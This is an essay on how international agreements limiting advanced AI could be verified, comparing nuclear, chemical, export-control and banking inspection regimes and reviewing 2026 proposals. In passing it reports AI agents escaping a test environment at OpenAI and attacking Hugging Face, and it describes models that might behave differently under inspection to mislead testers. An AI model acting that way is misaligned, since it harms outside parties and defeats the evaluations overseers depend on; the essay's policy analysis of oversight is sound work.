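Inspectors under earlier arms treaties could measure something physical. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which had identical first stages. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told them apart by their neutron readings. Model weights give no comparable outward sign of what a model will do. A limit on training compute avoids part of this difficulty, because electricity use and connections between chips are physical.

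In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) considered whether each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states could have an AI counterpart. She looked at whether it was technically possible, which institutions it would need, who would support it and how long it would take. She gave her three worked examples very different ratings.

Krawec gave her highest rating to a public database modelled on the one in which the IAEA collects news, research papers and other published information. The IAEA's software gathers new entries twice a day, and each analyst spends between five minutes and an hour a day checking them. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without anyone's permission. Krawec gave a medium rating to voluntary reports by AI companies, which already publish some safety information about their models. She gave a low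 rating to a confidential inventory of the hardware in each data centre, because no international body has the power to demand one.

An agreement on training runs would depend most on an inventory of chips. Scher and Thiergart rate such a registry as highly feasible within a year, but they assume that governments badly want an agreement. The inventory is technically simple, but it faces a political obstacle.

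Teams at Uppsala University in Sweden studied a database of 99 verification arrangements from arms control agreements between 1959 and 2015. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues count 31 agreements. They found that the parties to two-country agreements carried out the inspections themselves in 58 of 61 arrangements. In agreements with more members, an international body did so in 47 per cent of cases. International bodies ran only 21 per cent of all arrangements, but 9 of the 13 for checking a suspected violation. These figures show what states agreed to, not which inspectors were better at finding violations, and 13 arrangements are a very small sample.

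The Uppsala researchers drew different conclusions from the data. Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments begin by overseeing AI laboratories through bilateral arrangements while they prepare an international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international organisation that would deal with industry much as the OPCW does. It would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud services. Unusual computing patterns would automatically trigger an inspection, because states seldom accuse one another, especially when the suspect has a powerful ally.

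An automatic trigger would remove the need for an accuser, which has kept the chemical treaty's challenge inspections unused. But it would need a very low rate of false alarms. If the organisation monitored 1,000 data centres and each had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm every month, it would have to investigate about 120 false alarms a year, half as many visits as the OPCW makes to the whole chemical industry in a normal year. A host country could still refuse to admit the inspectors, as North Korea did.

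Staffing would also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors would also have to revise their methods continually, because AI changes much faster than chemical weapons do.

Baker reviewed three types of nuclear arms control agreement in 2023 and concluded that verifying limits on large-scale AI could become about as manageable as nuclear verification, but only if governments prepared. They would need secure ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and at least an incomplete inspection system already in place that they could quickly strengthen after a crisis. The IAEA followed roughly that path, since it already had inspectors and agreements when Iraq's secret nuclear programme exposed their limits.

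### Proposals made in 2026

The imagined agreement closely resembles the one in War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*. The main difference is that the article's version would allow large training runs if each side declared them in advance and accepted monitoring. The United States and China would each get warning of the other's progress without having to stop their own. This arrangement is easier to accept than a ban, but it would not stop a dangerous run that a country openly declares.

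The article's main example is the 1963 negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Scientists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. The article argues that AI would make such disputes worse, because better analysis of inspection data would also expose more secrets, so each side would want to allow less inspection.

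Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Their argument depends on how much a country could gain by cheating.

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, an open race is worth 1, and secretly racing alone is worth 5. If the other side detects the cheating in time, it races too, and the cheat gets only 1. Cheating is then worth less on average than restraint if the chance of detection is above 50 per cent. If a lead in AI could bring lasting dominance, worth 50 instead of 5, the chance of detection has to be above 96 per cent. War on the Rocks similarly warns that a country expecting a decisive lead has little reason to accept monitoring. Whether restraint is rational therefore depends partly on verification that does not yet exist.

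Lifland, Halstead and colleagues earlier published a plan that put international agreement first, but in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) they suggest that the United States might do better to limit its own companies first and expand the system later. They argue that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. That effect would last only while China depended on American work, and American regulators would learn nothing about what Chinese laboratories were doing. Domestic and international controls could use the same equipment, however. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the US government to speed up the development of verification technology now, before it knows whether it will need an agreement.

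Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* calls on governments to ban AI that vastly exceeds human abilities, because nobody knows how to control it. Inspectors can measure compute, but they would need an agreed test to decide whether a model fell under the ban, and the most dangerous time to find out would be after a developer had built it.

OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on 30 November 2026. It wants the industry to agree on how far AI may exceed human capabilities and to raise that limit as safeguards improve, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

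As training becomes more efficient, a limit on perplexity would hold up better than a fixed limit on compute. But inspectors cannot measure perplexity from outside the building. They would have to test the model and confirm that the developer had given them the right one. Scher and Thiergart think the methods for this are close to ready in theory, but doubt that existing chips are secure enough for rival states to rely on.

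### What is already in force

None of the current arrangements would let an inspector count a rival's chips. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It says that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, but nothing in it legally compels them to, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out. The writer used to negotiate binding agreements for the US committee that reviews foreign investments, which by law must be able to verify and enforce them. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the accord more favourably, as a step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves important questions open.

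According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed the company in September 2026 to having independent evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this. Such evaluators could see much more than a visiting inspector, but they could stay only as long as the company allowed and could report only on that company.

An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would make it government policy to place independent examiners inside AI developers, modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. Government agencies would define levels of danger and the safeguards required at each, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. Examiners would no longer have to rely on voluntary access, but the policy would still cover only American developers.

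The European Union has the strongest legal powers. The European Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must notify the Commission when a training run passes 10^25 FLOP. However, the Act excludes AI used only for military or national security purposes, where a state would be most likely to hide a forbidden run.

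The duty to report incidents also has a gap. The Act's definition of a serious incident fits physical damage better than a security breach, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The Commission has said in guidelines that it will also count serious cybersecurity breaches, but a company could challenge that reading.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect certain whistleblowers. How California applies the law will affect AI governance elsewhere, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026).

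The United States and China have so far set up only talks on AI. In September 2026 the US government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, Axios reported. These could help prevent a misunderstanding, and negotiators could use them to discuss inspections, but they do not let either side check what the other tells it.

The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for binding American rules, but not enough to overcome a presidential veto. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill backed by every Democrat would still need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks protection for whistleblowers at AI companies might attract that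 much support. Such protection would strengthen a form of verification that needs no new chips and no agreement with China.

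## What the regimes share, and where AI differs

The five questions about intrusiveness have different answers in each of the four regimes:

| Question | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical inspections | Export controls | Know-your-customer rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who are the watched? | States and the operators of some 1,400 sites | Weapons sites and several thousand chemical plants | Exporters, their foreign buyers and some foreign staff | Almost every adult in a rich country |
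| What do the watchers see? | Amounts of nuclear material, camera footage, samples | Production records, tanks, tests for listed chemicals | The item, the buyer and the stated use | Identity, income and payments |
| Who are the watchers? | IAEA inspectors | OPCW inspectors, with government escorts | Licensing officials and the exporters themselves | Banks, whose reports officials can search |
| What limits them? | Agreed access points, managed access, a veto over individual inspectors | Managed access, secrecy rules and, in the United States, warrants | An exemption for published information, but little court review | Notice of some requests for records, but none of a suspicious activity report |
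| What happens on refusal? | A report to the Security Council, where a veto may end the matter | A diplomatic dispute or, for an American owner, a judge's warrant | No licence and no goods | No account, and fines for a bank that does not check |

Banking controls monitor the most people and give them the least protection. The operator of a plutonium plant can limit inspectors to agreed points, and an American chemical company can insist on a warrant, but a bank customer can do neither. This is better explained by who helped write the rules than by how dangerous the activity is, since plutonium is far more dangerous than a current account. Governments and chemical companies helped write the rules that bind them, and ordinary depositors did not. AI companies will certainly help write the rules on AI. Unless legislators speak up for users, those rules will probably protect model weights better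 than people's conversations with a chatbot.

### Four patterns, and the cases that fit them badly

People accept close inspection of a few licensed sites more readily than light checks on everyone. The main American chemical trade associations supported inspections of their own members' factories. Less than two years later, about 250,000 people wrote to one regulator to oppose a banking rule that described checks many banks already made.

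Banking is also the worst fit for this pattern, because whole populations have since lived with such checks for decades. Customers see only a request for an identity document, not the monitoring, and anyone who refuses has to manage without an account. Their compliance is therefore weak evidence that they agree. An identity check on chatbot users could become routine in the same way, so a lack of protest would not show that the public accepted the monitoring behind it.

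Regimes that check declarations tend to miss undeclared activity, as they did in Iraq. North Korea fits this pattern least, because inspectors found evidence of undeclared plutonium work in samples from a declared laboratory. Inspectors can use the americium in plutonium to tell its age, but a training run leaves nothing that can be dated this way. The nearest equivalent for AI might be a model that performs better than its declared compute can explain, but a better algorithm would explain that just as well. Banks avoid part of the problem by monitoring payments instead of relying on what customers declare, but this requires monitoring every customer.

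Governments have usually granted strong powers after a shock. The Additional Protocol followed the discoveries in Iraq, and the PATRIOT Act followed the attacks of 11 September. Iran's 2015 agreement fits this pattern least well, because no disaster preceded it. Iran accepted some of the closest monitoring of any country not defeated in war, in return for sanctions relief.

Even the bombing of Hiroshima did not quickly lead to international controls. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, argues that it is too simple to say the bombings convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several people who shaped early nuclear policy thought they could not stop it, and governments took more than a decade to create the IAEA. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes bolder plans from 1944 to 1951 to give an international body a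 monopoly over dangerous nuclear work. Governments discussed these plans seriously, but the shock of the bombings did not make rivals trust one another, and the Soviet Union rejected the American version because it saw it as a way to preserve the American lead.

AI may have had a small shock of its own. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* recounts how, in July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information for their task. By December the US government had obtained a voluntary accord with AI companies and a dialogue with China, but no inspections. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes the dialogue as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control.

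According to a Foreign Affairs analysis, summarised in Romanian in Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, such incidents have had limited effect because they are remote from most people's lives and have not yet caused large-scale damage. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, recommends preparing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. Banking history supports this advice. After 11 September, Congress turned to identity checks, which were familiar and available, although they would not have stopped the hijackers.

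Detecting a violation seldom leads to enforcement when the violator has powerful friends. The threat of Russian and Chinese vetoes has protected Iran in 2026, but both countries voted for sanctions on it between 2006 and 2010. South Korea and Taiwan are the clearest exceptions, because their powerful friend, the United States, did the enforcing itself. Digi24 reports that both gave up early nuclear weapons programmes under intense American pressure, which combined security guarantees and market access with a threat to withdraw military support.

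Nobody could put that kind of pressure on the United States or China, so the penalties for breaking an AI agreement would have to be ones that each side could impose by itself. In a War on the Rocks article on arms control, Mark Daley suggests graduated steps such as closer inspection or a suspension of market access. FATF's grey list shows that penalties can work without a Security Council vote, although nobody has used it against an economy as large as China's.

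Some American opponents of limits think China would cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, argues that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own members did not. The Soviet biological weapons programme is good evidence for this fear, but it broke a treaty that had no inspectors. Uppsala University (2026) finds that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight. The objection is much weaker against an agreement that lets each side count the other's chips than against an unverified promise.

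### The case against the nuclear comparison

Most criticism of these precedents is about the nuclear one. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of them also stress how the two differ. She argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows what is likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Her argument is a good reason to study nuclear history but a weaker one to copy the IAEA, since most of the works she reviewed that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also describe its limits.

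One objection is that AI leaves no physical trace. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) point out that nuclear weapons require special materials, which inspectors can detect in tiny amounts. AI is mostly software with uses everywhere, so they conclude that the IAEA's methods would not work for it. Supporters of compute limits reply that chips are physical and scarce. This only partly answers the objection. Inspectors could count declared chips much as they count fuel rods, but they could not find a hidden data centre by wiping surfaces for traces, as they can with nuclear material.

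IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* responds to the critics by arguing that nuclear weapons are not necessarily easier to verify just because inspectors can count them. Under New START, the treaty on American and Russian long-range weapons that expired in February 2026, each side opened only part of its arsenal, after decades of negotiation. The article says countries need to submit only their riskiest AI models for testing, and that the real obstacle is a lack of political will. But a country that wanted to cheat would hold back the model that mattered most. Even a model it did submit might mislead testers by behaving differently during inspection, which uranium cannot do. Help Net Security compares such a model to malware that detects a test environment and stays inactive until it reaches a real target.

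The hardest difference to address is that model weights are easy to copy. Khan carried centrifuge designs to Pakistan, and Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, but Khan's designs were useless without thousands of precisely made parts. Someone with stolen weights needs only enough chips to run them. The attempt to control encryption code is a closer precedent, and a discouraging one, because the encryption program PGP spread around the world while the US government was still investigating its author. Officials therefore have to complete any checks on a model before anyone publishes or steals its weights.

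Critics also point out that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the bomb. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* notes that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, but voters choose the president and Congress can remove one. The heads of AI companies answer to investors, and their business depends on widely distributing technology that an army would keep under guard. The chemical and banking regimes answer much of this objection, since both place legal duties on private firms, and chemical companies have admitted foreign inspectors for more than 25 years.

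The regimes are a much weaker precedent on speed. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that the leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules. The chemical treaty's members took 27 years to list Novichoks, and the US Treasury still uses its 1972 threshold for cash reports. BIS rewrites its chip rules much faster, partly because Congress exempted it from the usual consultation. A regime that keeps pace with AI may therefore give the companies it regulates less protection.

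According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the important similarities between AI and nuclear technology end with scarce inputs, because nuclear technology has a sharp line between civil and military programmes and AI has none. Röhrlich replies that governments had to negotiate that line, and that most proliferation crises were disputes about where it lay. Iran's centrifuges support her view, since the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. The chemical treaty judges a substance by its purpose, but that test is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, whose owner may have thousands of purposes.

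In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) fear that the nuclear framing raises false expectations and distracts from rules for particular sectors. Afina and Lewis similarly prefer an approach like drug regulation, with staged releases and audits. Sector rules suit most uses of AI, such as reading medical scans, but they do not cover the period before release, when a developer may already have a model that can help attack computer networks.

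The last criticism is that the nuclear regime was less successful than it looks. Its admirers have a reasonable case. President Kennedy estimated in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb within a decade, and today nine do. Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credits a robust regime for this. Afina and Lewis call IAEA safeguards extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq, and in 2023 they still counted Iran as a success. The Foreign Affairs analysis gives much of the credit to other causes. Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost, Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads as apartheid was ending. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to have the bomb and built it.

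The two main criticisms partly undercut each other. AI's lack of traces is a serious problem if nuclear limits worked because uranium is traceable, but it matters less if they worked mostly because of alliances, costs and domestic politics. Those other causes are little help with AI, though, because AI gets cheaper every year and earns money for the companies that build it. Most governments also lost little by giving up the bomb and would lose far more by giving up AI.

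### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley draws three warnings from arms control and argues that together they form a loop. The first is that inspectors often cannot verify compliance without also seeing secrets. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, so satellites can count them. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector has to go inside and may learn a company's methods. A large AI data centre falls between the two. Its power supply is easy to see, but the same chips may serve a commercial product one week and an intelligence agency the next. A monitor checking one training run might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power.

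His next warning, that better analysis improves spying along with monitoring, applies even to very limited data. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if someone combined them with satellite images and hiring records. The inspected country also has to worry about what future AI systems could infer from data that a rival stores today.

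The third warning is that deciding how much uncertainty is acceptable is a political choice, not a technical one. During negotiations on a nuclear test ban, some scientists pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it was. Opponents of the ban assumed it would be easy and called the ban unverifiable.

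In Daley's loop, a country that fears spying restricts access. The restrictions leave doubt about whether it is complying, and politicians on the other side use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. The American rejection of the biological weapons protocol in 2001 fits this pattern well, because the US government called the inspections both too intrusive and too weak. The loop is a danger but not inevitable, since the chemical industry accepted treaty inspections once the rules protected its secrets.

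Daley's remedy is filterability. Monitoring should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected country should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The IAEA's cloth wipe comes close to this standard. UNSCOM failed it completely, because American agents used its equipment for eavesdropping. Daley admits that nobody knows whether AI monitoring could meet the standard against a determined state. He wants joint technical tests before negotiating positions harden, like those for nuclear test monitoring, although that work took two decades. Panda adds that good verification avoids worst-case thinking, because a regime that had to rule out every imaginable way of cheating would never begin.

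### A threshold that falls every year

Physics keeps the amount of uranium needed for a bomb fairly stable, so the IAEA does not have to revise its figure every year. But the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, by about a factor of three a year according to *Beyond Training*. The rate is uncertain, so it is worth seeing what happens if the requirement falls to a sixth each year instead:

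| Years from now | Falls to a third each year: FLOP | H100s for 90 days | Falls to a sixth each year: FLOP | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 60,000 | 10^26 | 60,000 |
| 3 | 4 × 10^24 | 2,200 | 5 × 10^23 | 280 |
| 5 | 4 × 10^23 | 250 | 10^22 | 8 |

Eight H100s fit in a single server. If each H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, the first run in the table costs about $260 million. Three years later, training a model with the same ability would cost about $10 million at the slower rate and $1.2 million at the faster one. Neither rate is likely to hold forever, and a small model that matches an older one on a benchmark may still lack some of its abilities. But even the slower rate would, within one presidential term, change who could build such a model.

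Legislators could respond by lowering the threshold each year so that it keeps covering the same ability. Regulators would begin by checking a handful of companies. Within three to five years they would also be checking universities and medium-sized firms, and at the faster rate they would eventually have to find out what individual servers were doing in ordinary offices. Legislators would also have to drop any exemption for small-scale computing. A regime that began with nuclear-style inspections would end up closer to bank monitoring or worse.

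The alternative is to raise the threshold so that it covers only the largest training runs of the day. Inspectors would still visit only a few data centres, and nearly everyone else could ignore them. But an ability that alarmed legislators in the first year would be available a few years later to thousands of organisations, none of which would have to report it. The same gap would open under an unchanged threshold, but more slowly. Daley adds that some models gain new abilities by using more compute to answer each question, without any new training run.

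Nuclear technology had a slower version of this problem. The gas diffusion plants that first enriched uranium on an industrial scale were enormous, while modern centrifuges do the same work with about a fiftieth of the electricity, in buildings that are much easier to hide. The IAEA responded with environmental sampling and wider declarations, and did not have to search homes. But centrifuges still need uranium, and the efficiency gain took decades, while the compute requirement would fall by a factor of 50 in less than four years at the slower rate.

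### Buying time for defences

The best reply to the threshold problem is that a limit on the largest runs may not have to work forever. The biggest developers usually reach a new ability first, and defenders can use the time before others can reach it with far fewer chips. It takes about five years at the slower rate, and about three at the faster, before 250 chips can do what once took 60,000. Anthropic tried a small version of this when it first shared its Mythos 5 model with a limited group of trusted users so that they could repair weaknesses in their software, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset*.

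Strengthening defenses works best against cyberattacks, because an engineer who repairs a software flaw protects everyone who installs the repair. It is harder against an engineered disease, since a vaccine for one virus may do nothing against the next. But an attacker still needs materials as well as advice, so governments could require companies that sell custom DNA to check what their customers are buying. When compute stops being scarce, officials can monitor other scarce materials instead of computer users.

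The interval disappears if someone publishes or steals the weights. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study of the Manhattan Project Hatz reviews, concluded that key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind even with security as tight as at Los Alamos. A developer's lead may therefore be shorter than the table suggests. If some future ability needed no scarce material and could not be defended against, a limit on the largest runs could only postpone the choice that worries Bostrom, though a few more years would still be worth having if someone used them.

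### What the public supports

Polls show wide support for limits on AI companies. When Gallup asked Americans in spring 2025 to choose between two policies, 80 per cent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", while 9 per cent wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, even with fewer such rules. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked whether people worried more that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight per cent said not far enough, and 21 per cent said too far.

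The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported in October 2025 that 64 per cent of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. Only 5 per cent wanted it built as fast as possible. The 64 per cent combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban, so it overstates support for either policy alone. All three polls predate the attack on Hugging Face.

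None of these questions mentioned who would have to be watched. In Gallup's question, the trade-off for safety was slower progress, and respondents might answer differently if it were having to show a passport to use a chatbot. But a check on everybody can still get majority support. In 2023 Pew found that 71 per cent of American adults favoured making people verify their age before using social media.

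In July 2025 Britain began requiring websites with pornography to check the ages of British visitors. A YouGov poll soon afterwards found that about seven in ten people supported the rules. But Proton, whose software can make a user appear to be in another country, reported that British sign-ups rose by more than 1,400 per cent within hours of the rules taking effect. Many people who approve of a check will evidently avoid it when it applies to them. An identity check on AI users would face the same difficulty wherever people could use a downloaded model instead.
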